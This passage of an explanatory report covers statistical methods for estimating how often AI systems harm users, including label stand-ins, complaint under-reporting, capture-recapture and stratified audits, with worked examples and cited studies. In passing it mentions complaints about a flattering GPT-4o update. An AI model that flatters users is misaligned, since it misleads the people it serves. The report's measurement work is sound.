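The part in brackets is the average calibration error of the stand-ins. In the example with stand-ins of 50 per cent, it is 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10. The whole expression is 0.18 × (−0.10) = −0.018, so the estimate is 1.8 percentage points too high. When older outputs get less weight, the same formula holds with each output's weight in place of 1/N.

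The stand-ins for missing labels don't have to identify which outputs did harm, but their average has to match the harm rate among the unlabelled outputs. The company can check calibration only on labelled outputs. The result of that check also applies to unlabelled ones if, among outputs with the same score, harmful and harmless ones are equally likely to get a label. If staff never audit any flagged outputs, the company can't use its data to confirm the stand-ins for that group.

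Prati and de Faria checked the relationship by distorting the stand-ins in several ways across 1,600 simulations. When labels were selective but prompt, each 0.10 of calibration error shifted the estimated recall by about 0.035, and a straight line explained 99 per cent of the variation between the types of stand-in. When labels were also late, the line fitted well only with separate calibration errors for flagged and unflagged cases.

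### Tests on simulated loans

The main simulation has 2,000 loan applications. The predictor flags those with a high risk of default, and the lender learns the outcome of every unflagged application but of only some flagged ones. The stand-ins come from the true probability of default plus random noise, which is better information than any company has. Prati and de Faria also tried stand-ins calibrated during the stream from the labels received so far. The table gives the average recall bias over 200 runs, compared with having every label at once. Dashes mark combinations they did not report.

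| Estimate | Random tenth of flagged cases labelled | Bad loans more likely to be labelled | All labels arrive, bad ones slowly | Random tenth labelled, bad ones slowly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled cases only | −0.434 | −0.277 | −0.003 | −0.438 |
| Weighting, true probabilities | −0.030 | −0.006 | – | – |
| Weighting, wrong probabilities | – | +0.227 | – | – |
| Stand-ins near the true probability | +0.013 | +0.031 | +0.055 | +0.094 |
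| Stand-ins calibrated during the stream | −0.018 | +0.036 | +0.047 | +0.066 |

With a random tenth labelled, both corrections removed most of the bias. Weighting varied much more from run to run, with a standard deviation of 0.141 compared with 0.025 for the near-true stand-ins. The estimate draws on about the last 100 cases, of which roughly 25 are flagged, so the weighted estimate usually depends on two or three audited loans, each counted ten times.

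In the second column, flagged bad loans had a 30 per cent chance of a label and flagged good ones only 5 per cent. Weighting still worked with these exact probabilities, but failed with a single probability for all flagged loans. In the chatbot example, the same probabilities would give labels to 24 of the 80 harmful flagged answers and 6 of the 120 harmless ones. A company that saw labels for 30 of its 200 flagged answers would assume a 15 per cent chance for each and multiply the 24 harms by 6.67. It would then estimate 160 harms among the flagged answers instead of 80, and an overall harm rate of 18 per cent.

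Stand-ins were more robust here, but the simulation made this easier because the scores were already close to the truth and the calibration could also learn from the unflagged loans, all of which had labels. A company that set its stand-ins to 80 per cent, the harm frequency among those 30 labelled answers, would also arrive at 18 per cent.

### When harm takes longer to confirm

Delay alone caused little error. When the delay averaged 25 cases and was unrelated to the outcome, recall estimated from labelled cases was off by only 0.007, because the delay was short compared with the memory of 100 cases.

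The last two columns of the table show the results when bad loans took an average of 60 cases to confirm and good loans took 5. With selective labels, the near-true stand-ins removed 79 per cent of the bias but left the recall estimate 0.094 too high. When every label eventually arrived, the stand-ins made a nearly unbiased estimate worse.

Suppose 10 of 100 chatbot answers are harmful, and each of the 100 has a stand-in of 0.1 until staff confirm whether it was harmful. Staff confirm harmless answers after 5 days and harmful ones after 60. By day 30, they have confirmed all 90 harmless answers, so the 10 still waiting are all harmful. The stand-ins for those 10 add up to 1, so the estimated harm rate is 1 per cent instead of 10. A stand-in of 0.1 was right on average for all 100 answers, but every answer still waiting is harmful, so the right average for those is 1.

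In the simulation, this shortfall was proportionally larger among unflagged cases, which had the lowest stand-ins. The table therefore left out a larger share of the harms the predictor had missed than of those it had caught, which made recall look too high.

Counting only labelled cases worked in the third column because recall depends only on harmful cases, and these took equally long to confirm whether or not the predictor had flagged them. It would not work for the harm rate. In the example, the labelled answers on day 30 include no harmful ones, so the estimated rate would be zero.

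### Card fraud and network intrusions

Prati and de Faria then used two real datasets: the card payments on which Awad and Sengar tested oversampling, and 148,517 records of normal network traffic and attacks. They simulated the delays and again labelled every unflagged case and a random tenth of the flagged ones. They trained and calibrated the predictor using only labels that had arrived. The table shows the average recall bias over 15 runs.

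| Estimate | Fraud, no delay | Fraud, two kinds of delay | Attacks, no delay | Attacks, two kinds of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled cases only | −0.426 | −0.416 and −0.422 | −0.235 | −0.248 and −0.266 |
| Weighting, true probabilities | −0.005 | −0.004 and −0.003 | 0.000 | 0.000 and 0.000 |
| Calibrated stand-ins | −0.010 | −0.140 and −0.137 | −0.004 | −0.004 and −0.004 |

Stand-ins look excellent on the attack data, but recall hides part of their error. The harm rate also depends on *precision*, the share of flagged cases that are harmful:

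harm rate = share flagged × precision / recall

For the chatbot, this is 0.2 × 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.1. On the attack data, the stand-ins made precision about 0.09 too low but barely changed recall, so an attack rate calculated from the same table would be about a tenth too low. In one run the researchers examined more closely, the stand-ins for unlabelled flagged cases averaged 0.862, although 96 per cent of those cases were attacks.

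The error was worse for delayed fraud labels. About 0.7 per cent of flagged payments were fraudulent, but the stand-ins implied about 0.2 per cent. This error would have put the overall fraud rate at less than half its true level.

Uncalibrated scores produced the opposite error, because oversampling had made the predictor assign far too high a probability of fraud to the payments it flagged. Using these scores in place of labels raised the estimated precision by 0.89. With about a quarter of payments flagged, this implies that more than 20 per cent of all payments were fraudulent, when the true figure was 0.17 per cent.

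Weighting did better here because the estimate covered the whole stream and the researchers knew the exact selection probabilities. When they discounted older payments, so that the estimate used the equivalent of about 1,000 payments, weighting became unusable on the fraud data. Its recall estimates had an average bias of −0.29 and a standard deviation of 0.41, because they were based on the equivalent of fewer than two frauds.

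### Stand-ins in use, and a way to correct them

Pinterest also uses predicted scores as stand-ins for labels, so that it can compare versions of its service without labelling a new sample for each. In *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere*, Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) describe a system that groups content by predicted score and uses the company's regular labelled sample to estimate how common a category is in each group. It then applies these shares to the mix of scores in the content that each version's users see. In about 300 checks, the system's 95 per cent interval contained the estimate from direct labelling 92 per cent of the time.

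The estimate from the stand-ins was less accurate for a new filter that removed items with high scores. Direct labelling showed a 19.4 per cent fall in the targeted category, whereas the stand-ins showed 27.0 per cent. For a second category, direct labelling showed a 23.5 per cent fall and the stand-ins 36.0 per cent. Chance could explain part of the gap, but a calibration learned before a change may not hold after it, especially if the change acts on the same score. An AI company that judged a new safety filter this way might overstate its benefit.

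A company with some randomly selected labels can use them to correct its stand-ins. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) starts from the average prediction for all cases and adds a weighted average of the errors found in the labelled ones. Suppose the chatbot company uses stand-ins of 0.5 for each flagged answer and 0.025 for each unflagged one, which add up to 120 harms. For the 20 audited flagged answers, the stand-ins add up to 10 harms, but staff find 8. Each audited answer counts as ten, so the overestimate of 2 becomes 20. The company subtracts this from 120 and gets 100, the correct total.

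*Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022) relies on predictions alone. This can work well with very few labels, but it doesn't correct errors in the predictions. The combined method needs a known, non-zero chance of selection for every case. If that condition holds, bad predictions make its estimate less precise but don't bias it. Good predictions can make the estimate considerably more precise than weighting alone. The researchers tested the combined method on fixed datasets where labels were available on request, so its performance with late labels is unknown.

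### Labels that arrive after the estimate has moved on

A label can correct the current estimate only if it arrives while its output is still in the reporting window. Suppose an airline reports its chatbot's harm rate over the last 30 days. Moffatt complained 86 days after the chatbot's answer, eight weeks after that answer would have left the window. If all labels took that long, the reported rate would be based entirely on stand-ins for missing labels, which Prati and de Faria describe as "the model's own calibrated belief".

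A fading memory has the same limit. In the earlier example, confirming a harm after 25 outputs raised the estimate by 0.47 percentage points, but the same label after 500 outputs would raise it by only 0.004 points.

Prati and de Faria ran the loan simulation with a window of 100 cases and an average delay of 150. The recall bias was only +0.008, but labels no longer corrected the table, so this result reflects the quality of the simulated stand-ins. In practice, a new chatbot version could double the harm rate without changing the scores, and the reported rate would stay the same until labels for that version corrected the calibration.

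A window longer than the delay avoids this problem but reacts more slowly to changes. The company can also publish the share of each estimate that comes from labels. Prati and de Faria's software calculates this share and leaves recall blank when a window contains no labelled harm.

### Complaints do not label the other outputs

In all of these tests of selective labelling, the unflagged cases eventually received labels, including "no harm" labels. Unlike complaints, these labels provided many cases for calibration and revealed every harm that the predictor had missed.

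If complaints were the only labels, even perfectly calibrated stand-ins would overestimate harm. Suppose 10,000 outputs each have a 2 per cent chance of harm, and all 200 harmed customers complain. The stand-ins initially add up to 200 harms, which is correct. As complaints arrive, 200 stand-ins change from 0.02 to 1. The other 9,800 stay at 0.02 and add another 196 harms, so the estimate rises to 396, almost double the true number.

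The company could fix this by changing the stand-in to 0 for every output with no complaint after 90 days. The estimate would return to 200, but only because every harmed customer complained.

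## How reporting bias distorts the harm rate

Harmed customers rarely all complain. If only one in twenty of those 200 customers had done so, the company would have 10 complaints. Counting every silent output as harmless would then give a harm rate of 0.1 per cent instead of 2. The number of reports a company can expect depends on four quantities multiplied together, plus any reports that turn out to be wrong:

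expected reports = exposure × harm rate × reporting probability × share arrived + false reports

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000,000 answers, 0.1 per cent of them do harm, and 5 per cent of the harmed users eventually complain. That makes 1,000 harms and 50 complaints. If 45 per cent of those complaints arrive within two weeks, the company has about 23 by then, and 10 unfounded complaints would raise the count to about 33.

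The company can count its outputs, use a nowcast to estimate the share of complaints that have arrived so far, and investigate complaints to remove the unfounded ones. The corrected complaint rate is then the harm rate multiplied by the probability that a harm is reported.

### Two harm rates that produce the same reports

The same 50 complaints could come from a chatbot that does half as much harm to users who complain twice as often.

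| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Harm rate | 0.1 per cent | 0.05 per cent |
| Harms | 1,000 | 500 |
| Reporting probability | 5 per cent | 10 per cent |
| Expected reports | 50 | 50 |

No analysis of the counts can tell A from B. With h again for the harm rate and r for the reporting probability, each output leads to a report with probability hr. If outputs are independent of one another, the chance of getting exactly k reports from N outputs is:

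P(k) = (number of ways to choose k outputs from N) × (hr)^k × (1 − hr)^(N − k)

As in Chapelle's likelihood, h and r appear only as a product. That product is 0.00005 for both chatbots, so each count is as likely for one as for the other. The dates of the reports don't distinguish the chatbots either, because a shared delay distribution changes both formulas in the same way.

Any harm rate h and reporting rate r whose product is 0.005 per cent fit the data equally well. The harm rate could be as low as 0.005 per cent, if users report every harm, or as high as 100 per cent, if they report one harm in 20,000. Genuine reports therefore set only a lower limit on the harm rate. A Bayesian model will still return separate estimates of h and r, but the split comes from the model's starting assumptions.

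### How often victims report

For consumer fraud, surveys can measure the reporting probability by asking people whether they have been victims and whom they told. Anderson (2021), in *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?*, analysed three such surveys sponsored by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 2005, 2011 and 2017.

| Where victims complained | Share of victims |
|---|---|
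| Anyone beyond family and friends | About 45 per cent |
| Seller or manufacturer | 30 per cent |
| Bank, card company or other payment service | About 12 per cent |
| Government agency or Better Business Bureau (a private complaints body) | 4.8 per cent |
| Government agency | Under 3 per cent |

The reporting probability therefore depends on who receives the complaints. Like a seller, an AI company that counts complaints to its own support desk may hear from far more of its harmed users than a regulator does.

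The complaint rate also depends on the type of harm. Of the people billed for something they never agreed to buy, 61 per cent complained to someone, compared with less than 20 per cent of those who paid for a fraudulent computer repair. An unexpected bill is easy to notice, but a computer's owner may never learn that a repair was worthless. About 20 per cent of debt-relief fraud victims complained to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau, compared with fewer than 1 per cent of people who bought fraudulent weight-loss products. At those rates, 100 complaints to these organisations would imply about 500 victims of debt-relief fraud, but more than 10,000 victims of weight-loss fraud.

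Complaint rates can be much lower still. In a paper on the FTC's website, Raval compared the numbers of victims and complaints in four law enforcement cases. In each case, there were several orders of magnitude fewer complaints than victims. Areas with more victims did have more complaints, so the complaints gave some indication of where the harm was.

Estimates of unreported losses vary widely with the assumed reporting probability. People aged 60 and over reported losing $2.4 billion to fraud in 2024. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Older Americans lost $2.4 billion to scams in 2024, FTC says*, the FTC estimated the true loss at between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion, depending on the method. That would mean victims reported between 3 and 24 per cent of the money lost.

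A fixed multiplier can also make an estimate look more informative than it is. Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) put US losses from online scams and crimes in 2024 at $119 billion or more, 7.2 times the $16.6 billion reported to the FBI. The group's estimate for 2025 was $148.2 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), again just over seven times the reported figure on which it was based. If the group used nearly the same multiplier in both years, the 26 per cent rise in its estimate mainly repeats the rise in reports, and we can't tell from it whether victims had become more willing to report.

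Drug safety has better measurements of under-reporting, because researchers can monitor patients closely and check how many of the side effects they find reached the official reporting system. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. The median estimate was that 94 per cent of side effects went unreported, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 82 to 98 per cent. If 18 per cent of harms were reported, at one end of that range, 50 reports would imply about 280 harms; if 2 per cent were reported, at the other end, they would imply 2,500.

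Doctors sometimes fail to report even life-threatening drug reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which the skin detaches. Only 4 per cent reached the national monitoring programme. In Australian studies, the reporting rate was 47.5 per cent for one group of severe allergic reactions and 71.6 per cent for severe skin reactions at a single centre.

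An AI company cannot use one of these rates directly, because the fraud surveys cover people who could describe what had happened to them, and the drug studies cover reactions that someone was looking for. Neither kind of study would include a user who never finds out that a chatbot's advice was wrong.

### Why harmed users stay silent

A complaint requires several steps, so the reporting probability is itself a product:

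reporting probability = chance of noticing the harm × chance of linking it to the AI × chance of then reporting it

If half of harmed users notice the harm, 40 per cent of those link it to the AI, and a quarter of those complain, then 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 5 per cent of harmed users complain. A fall in any of these fractions makes the AI look safer, even if the harm rate is unchanged.

Slow harms are the easiest to miss. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, warns that subtle persuasion or growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a distinct event to report. Every incident in its data came through a third party, such as a journalist or a regulator, rather than from a child's own account.

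Victims may recognise a harm without knowing which AI system caused it. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, found that more than a third of the entries in the AI Incident Database since 2023 involved an unknown AI developer. When a deepfake scam circulates on Facebook, the reports list Facebook's owner, Meta, but usually not the tool that made the video, so the tool's developer appears safer than it is.

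Someone who lost money by trusting a chatbot, or who told it about suicidal thoughts, may not want to describe the conversation to the company. Shame probably lowers reporting most for the most private uses. Other people don't know how to report. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Patients lack knowledge on how to report adverse drug reactions* describes a review of 21 studies in which patients were unaware of the reporting system or confused by it. In the fraud surveys, more educated victims were more likely to complain. A long complaint form might therefore cause the harm rate to be underestimated most for the users who find the form hardest to complete.

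A harm is less likely to be counted if it occurs in a language that few reporters or support staff read. The study of incidents involving children drew on three public databases that rely mainly on English-language sources. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares AI incidents with company disclosures, notes that databases built from media coverage over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies.

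A harmed user may stop using the product, and a survey of current users would then miss them. Suppose a chatbot harms 100 of its 1,000 users in a month, and 50 of the 100 cancel their accounts without complaining. A survey of the remaining users would find 50 harmed among 950, or 5.3 per cent, when the true rate is 10 per cent. To count the users who left, the company would have to survey former users as well.

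When users report minor harms less often than serious ones, complaints undercount harms and overstate the share that are serious. Suppose a chatbot causes 100 serious harms, of which users report half, and 900 minor ones, of which they report 5 per cent. The company receives 50 + 45 = 95 reports, covering less than a tenth of the harms. Serious harms make up 53 per cent of the reports but only 10 per cent of all harms. Something similar happens in the US Food and Drug Administration's database of drug reports, where about half of the reports each year are serious. *An Updated 16-Year Pharmacovigilance Analysis of Neuropsychiatric Safety Profiles* attributes this partly to under-reporting of milder cases and partly to rules that require manufacturers to report serious ones.

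### Publicity, campaigns and duplicates

Other influences raise the number of reports and make an AI look more dangerous than before, even if its outputs have not changed. *Comprehensive Analysis of Gastrointestinal Injury Induced by Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* names three that affect drug reports:

- The *notoriety effect* is an increase in reports about a newly identified side effect.
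- The *spillover effect* is an increase in reports about related drugs when one drug is under scrutiny.
- The *Weber effect* is a peak in reports soon after a drug comes on the market, followed by a decline.

A lawsuit over one chatbot's medical advice might prompt complaints about a rival's. A new model might draw many complaints in its first month because users are watching it closely, then appear to improve as their attention fades. Comparing its first month with the previous model's first month would be fairer than comparing it with the previous model's last month.

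Publicity probably explains part of the growth in recorded AI incidents. Reports in the AI Incident Database rose by 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024, and one of its editors, Daniel Atherton, told Booth that the increase partly reflected greater media scrutiny. He also said that journalists cover only some incidents and that some of those never reach the database. The database can therefore miss many incidents and still overstate how fast they are increasing.

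The severity of the worst known case is also an unreliable guide to risk. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) infer that the upper limit of AI incident severity appears to be rising, citing the progression from invented refund policies in 2022 to wrongful-death suits in 2025. Capabilities and uses did change in those years. But with many more users, and more lawyers and journalists looking for cases, the worst reported harm would probably have become more severe even if the risk per conversation had stayed the same.

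An organised campaign that encourages harmed users to come forward raises the reporting probability, and the extra complaints are genuine. If a campaign instead asks supporters to complain whether or not they were harmed, it adds false reports. A sudden group of similarly worded complaints could come from either kind of campaign, so the company has to check the conversations behind them before discarding any.

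Duplicate reports also inflate the count unless the company links them. Once they are linked, the number of people who reported each fault gives information about faults that nobody reported.

### Press reports compared with mandatory crash reports

Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to compare publicly reported AI incidents with a more complete record. California requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report each collision to its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days. They must also report their mileage, and they face penalties if they don't comply. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with the press-based AI Incident Database.

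The study found 75 incidents in the database between July 2014 and February 2025, described in 565 press reports. Counting reports instead of incidents would have made the total about seven and a half times as large. The mean delay between an incident and its report was 170 days.

The main comparison begins in January 2019. The database had 0 to 4 incidents a month, while the DMV received up to 22 collision reports in a month. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123. Abraham and colleagues also shifted the series against each other by up to six months in either direction. The highest correlation was 0.199, at two months, and none of the correlations was statistically significant.

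They also used fixed rules to sort the months of each series into six phases, such as "rapid expansion", based on the level of the count and its recent trend. The two series fell into the same phase in 15.3 per cent of months, and chance alone would have produced 9.7 per cent. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was:

kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

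The press and DMV series could have been in the same phase in at most 46 per cent of months. The press series had no incidents in the other 54 per cent, which put those months in a phase that the DMV series never entered.

The two series disagreed most clearly after October 2023, when a Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged a pedestrian. Cruise suspended its operations, and its collisions, which had numbered six to eight a month, fell to almost none. Over the next six months, the average number of press incidents rose slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount. Anyone relying on the press count would have missed the improvement. A method for detecting sudden shifts found five in the DMV series but only three in the press series, two of which came in the same months as DMV shifts.

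Abraham and colleagues conclude that press data alone cannot recover the pattern in the mandatory reports. Several details make the size of the disagreement uncertain:

- **The overlap period.** They give it as January 2019 to February 2025 and count 85 months, but those dates cover only 74. The percentages fit 85, since 13 matching months out of 85 is 15.3 per cent. Counting 85 months from January 2019 leads to January 2026, eleven months after the press data end. If the analysis entered zeros for those months, it treated missing data as an absence of incidents and weakened the match.
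- **The delay model.** The fitted curve is log-normal, meaning that the logarithm of the delay follows a bell curve, with parameters 2.84 and 2.59. It implies a median of 17 days and a mean of about 490, not 170. Leaving out delays of more than five years, as the researchers did, would lower the mean to about 110. They corrected recent counts over six months, by which time 95 per cent of reports should have arrived, but the curve implies only 82 per cent, or 85 without the longest delays.
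- **The test for delay.** An appendix describes the press series as based on incident dates. If the comparison used that series, its dates already excluded the reporting delay, and shifting it by a few months would not test whether late reporting caused the mismatch.
- **The events counted.** The press incidents were not all Californian or all collisions. They include a fatal crash in Arizona and allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance system.

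Small monthly counts also limit the correlation. Suppose there are about 10 collisions a month, with a standard deviation of 5, and the press covers a random 7 per cent of them. Most months would then have zero or one press incident, and the expected correlation would be only about 0.4, even with unbiased coverage. The actual correlation of 0.123 is lower, which suggests that selective coverage or the different scope of the two records also reduced it.

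The mileage data show why a denominator is useful. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the database recorded 39 incidents and companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California, a rate of 1.67 per million miles. The rate fell over the period while the raw count stayed flat. Abraham and colleagues suggest that the count reflected growing use rather than growing risk, but neither trend was statistically significant.

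There is no mandatory record of deepfake incidents to compare with, so researchers tried to correct for publicity instead. In their model of 296 incidents, a rise of one standard deviation in Google searches for "deepfake" was associated with 88 per cent more recorded incidents, but the effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.121). Searches may also rise because deepfakes are doing more harm, so correcting for public attention could remove some of the real harm from the estimate.

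They argue that experts who know an industry can learn more from incident reports than an automatic analysis can. Using only the database, they identified Cruise's arrival in California and its withdrawal as turning points. But they already knew this history and did not test the approach with an independent panel.

### Estimating silence from repeat reports

When several people can report the same fault, the reports after the first show how readily people report it. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) uses this idea to study reports of damaged trees and other problems in New York City and Chicago.

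Their model assumes that, while a problem exists, reports about it arrive at random at a constant average rate λ. The first report proves that the problem exists. The analyst then counts only later reports, up to the time when someone inspects the problem or a fixed period ends:

λ = number of later reports / total time watched after the first report

Suppose ten faults in an airline's chatbot each cause it to give many customers wrong answers. The airline watches the faults for a combined total of 200 days after their first reports and receives 20 further reports, so λ = 20 / 200 = 0.1 reports per fault per day. Including the ten first reports would give 0.15, which is too high, because a fault enters the data only if it has a first report.

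The average wait for a first report is 1/λ, here 10 days. The chance that a fault lasting T days never draws a report is exp(−λT). For a fault that lasts 30 days, this is exp(−3), or 5 per cent, and for one that lasts 7 days, it is exp(−0.7), or 50 per cent. If the airline knows of ten faults that lasted 7 days each, there were probably about 20 in total.

Liu and colleagues applied the method to 223,416 requests about New York's street trees between 2017 and 2020. They found that, for an average-sized tree, reporting depended strongly on both the type of problem and its location.

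| Problem | Estimated delay before first report, Manhattan | Queens |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous tree in poor condition | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
| Illegal damage to a tree | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
| Roots affecting a sewer or pavement | 111.3 days | 221.2 days |

Neighbourhoods with higher incomes and more college graduates tended to report faster. Neighbourhoods with higher estimated reporting rates had, if anything, slightly fewer recorded problems per tree, so the raw counts would not have reliably shown which neighbourhoods under-reported. The researchers also checked their estimates using storms, where they knew roughly when the damage occurred.

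The method requires reports to be independent of one another. It would suit an AI fault that many strangers encounter, such as a public chatbot giving every customer the same wrong baggage limit. It is less suited to a viral fault. When complaints about the flattering GPT-4o update spread on social media in 2025, one complaint could prompt the next. Prompted complaints raise λ and make unreported faults seem rarer than they are. A notice that the company already knows about a fault has the opposite effect, because it discourages repeat reports.

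Liu and colleagues warn that the method does not easily handle private problems, such as bed bugs in a flat. Most harmful conversations are also private. Only Moffatt could report the chatbot's answer about bereavement fares, so the lack of a second report does not indicate how many other customers received wrong answers and stayed silent. Even for the city's trees, the model needed an extra term that gave each problem a 66 per cent chance of drawing no repeat reports, whatever the value of λ. We cannot tell from the repeat rate how many such problems went unreported.

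The method also measures how often people report a fault, which is different from the chance that each harmed user complains. If the airline's typical fault harms 50 customers a day and draws 0.1 reports a day, only 0.2 per cent of harmed customers complain. To calculate this, the airline has to search its logs for the wrong answer and count the customers that answer harmed. It could then apply the 0.2 per cent to similar faults that are harder to search for.

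### Estimating silence from overlapping sources

Private harms can still appear in two separate records, for instance a company's complaints log and a bank's list of disputed payments. The *overlap method*, also called capture–recapture, uses the number of harms that appear in both:

estimated total = harms in first source × harms in second source / harms in both

Suppose customers report 100 harms to an AI company and banks record 60, with 12 on both lists. The customer reports include 12 of the banks' 60 cases, or 20 per cent. If they include the same share of all harms, the total is 100 / 0.20 = 500. The two lists together contain 148 different harms, so another 352 would appear on neither.

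This calculation assumes that being on one list does not change a harm's chance of being on the other. Suppose the second list copies much of the first, so that they have 48 cases in common. The estimate falls to 100 × 60 / 48 = 125, and the lists appear nearly complete. If customers instead go to their bank only when the company has ignored them, the overlap is too small and the estimate too high. The estimate also rises if the company fails to recognise that two records describe the same harm. If it identified only 6 of the 12 matches, it would estimate 1,000 harms.

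Even sources that never share information can give a false total when some harms are easier to report than others. In the earlier example of 100 serious harms and 900 minor ones, suppose each of two sources independently records half of the serious harms and 5 per cent of the minor ones.

| | True harms | First source | Second source | Expected in both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
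| Serious | 100 | 50 | 50 | 25 | 100 |
| Minor | 900 | 45 | 45 | 2.25 | 900 |
| Combined | 1,000 | 95 | 95 | 27.25 | 331 |

Separate estimates give the right totals, but the combined estimate leaves out two-thirds of the harms. The separate estimate for minor harms would be very uncertain in practice because it depends on about two matches.

*Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) used overlapping lists to estimate unrecorded cases of the nerve disease ALS among military personnel after the 1991 Gulf War. The recorded rates were 0.57 cases per 100,000 people a year among those deployed to the war and 0.38 among the others. Correcting for unrecorded cases raised the rates to 0.76 and 0.44, and the deployed group's relative risk from 1.5 to 1.7. The estimated number of cases in the deployed group ranged from 40 to 53 across six models.

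With more than two sources, an analyst can model some of the dependence between them. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) gives each incident a string of ones and zeros showing which reporting systems recorded it. Incidents that no system recorded would have only zeros, so they are missing from the data, and the model estimates how many there were. It also estimates the number of deaths in them, since unrecorded incidents may differ in size from recorded ones.

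The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor are poor candidates for this method because both depend on news articles, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out. A widely covered story is likely to enter both, while a harm that no journalist hears about will enter neither, so an estimate based on the overlap between the two sources would underestimate the total number of AI harms.

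Company complaints and hospital records would be more independent of each other, but someone would need permission to match them. Outsiders generally cannot see developers' internal incident reports. Authorities will receive some reports under the EU AI Act, but Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody is required to combine or publish them. A company could use a random audit as one of its two lists, so that it would not need to find a second independent source.

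Both methods also miss harms that had no chance of being reported. If the chatbot in the example harmed another 500 people who never realised it, they would be on neither the company's list nor the banks', and the estimate would still be 500.

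## Using audits to measure what complaints miss

A random audit could find the 500 users who never realised that a chatbot had harmed them, because an auditor who picks conversations at random does not depend on the user noticing anything. The auditor also sets each output's chance of selection, so the reporting probability drops out of the calculation:

expected harms found = outputs audited × harm rate

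Chatbots A and B each received 50 reports, although A did twice as much harm. A random audit of 40,000 outputs from each would find about 40 harmful outputs for A and 20 for B. This assumes that reviewers recognise harmful outputs and that users cannot delete conversations before the auditor draws the sample.

### How many outputs to read

Reviewers must read many outputs to audit a rare harm because most outputs are harmless. If the harm rate is h, the chance that n randomly chosen outputs include no harm is (1 − h)^n, or about exp(−nh). This chance falls to 5 per cent when nh is 3, so an audit that finds no harm gives a 95 per cent upper confidence bound of about 3/n on the harm rate.

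| Outputs audited, none harmful | Highest plausible harm rate | Harms this would mean in 1,000,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 per cent | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1 per cent | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01 per cent | 100 |

Measuring a harm rate takes more work than setting an upper limit on it. The relative standard error is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of harms found, so a margin of plus or minus 20 per cent at 95 per cent confidence requires finding about 96 harms. At a harm rate of 0.1 per cent, reviewers would have to read about 96,000 outputs.

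*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) estimates that measuring the rate of an event with a probability of 1 in 100,000 may take about a million samples, which would yield around ten occurrences. Its method saves effort by steering a model, as it writes, towards the kinds of answer that might contain the event. Laboratories can use this method to test a model on prompts they choose, but not to audit answers that users have already received.

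### A stratified audit of a million outputs

A company auditing past outputs can save effort by sampling risky ones more heavily. In a *stratified* audit, it divides the outputs into groups and draws a separate random sample from each. For example, if a predictor gives 10,000 of a chatbot's 1,000,000 outputs a high risk score, the company could put those in one group and the rest in another, then audit a larger share of the high-risk group.

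| Group | Outputs | Audited | Found harmful | Estimated harms | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-scored | 10,000 | 1,000 | 80 | 800 | 86 |
| Low-scored | 990,000 | 4,000 | 2 | 495 | 350 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 82 | 1,295 | 360 |

Each group's estimate is its size multiplied by the share of its audited outputs that were harmful, which is a simple form of inverse-probability weighting. For a group of N outputs, of which reviewers read n and found a share p harmful:

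standard error = N × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The total standard error is √(86² + 350²) = 360. A plain random audit of 5,000 outputs, without the scores, would have had a standard error of about 510.

About 94 per cent of the remaining variance comes from the low-scored group, where reviewers found only two harms. Each one counts as 247.5 harms in the estimate. If reviewers had found three, the estimate would have been about 1,540, and if they had found one, about 1,050.

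### Why two finds need a different interval

The usual 95 per cent interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from about 590 to 2,000 harms. It relies on the *normal approximation*, which assumes that errors follow a symmetrical bell curve. That assumption is poor for a count as small as two. For the low-scored group alone, the same method gives an interval from −190 to 1,180 harms, even though the number of harms cannot be negative.

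An exact Poisson calculation shows that finding two harms is compatible with an expected count from 0.24 to 7.2, so the low-scored group could contain between 60 and 1,790 harms. Combining this with an exact interval for the high-scored group gives a total of roughly 830 to 2,600 harms, so the normal interval's upper limit is too low.

The normal interval does worse when the audit happens to find no harms in the low-scored group. If that group really contains 495 harms, an audit of 4,000 outputs has about a 14 per cent chance of this result. The company would then estimate 800 harms in total, with a standard error of only 86. Its interval would run from about 630 to 970, far below the true total of 1,295, and the company couldn't tell from the sample that the interval was too narrow.

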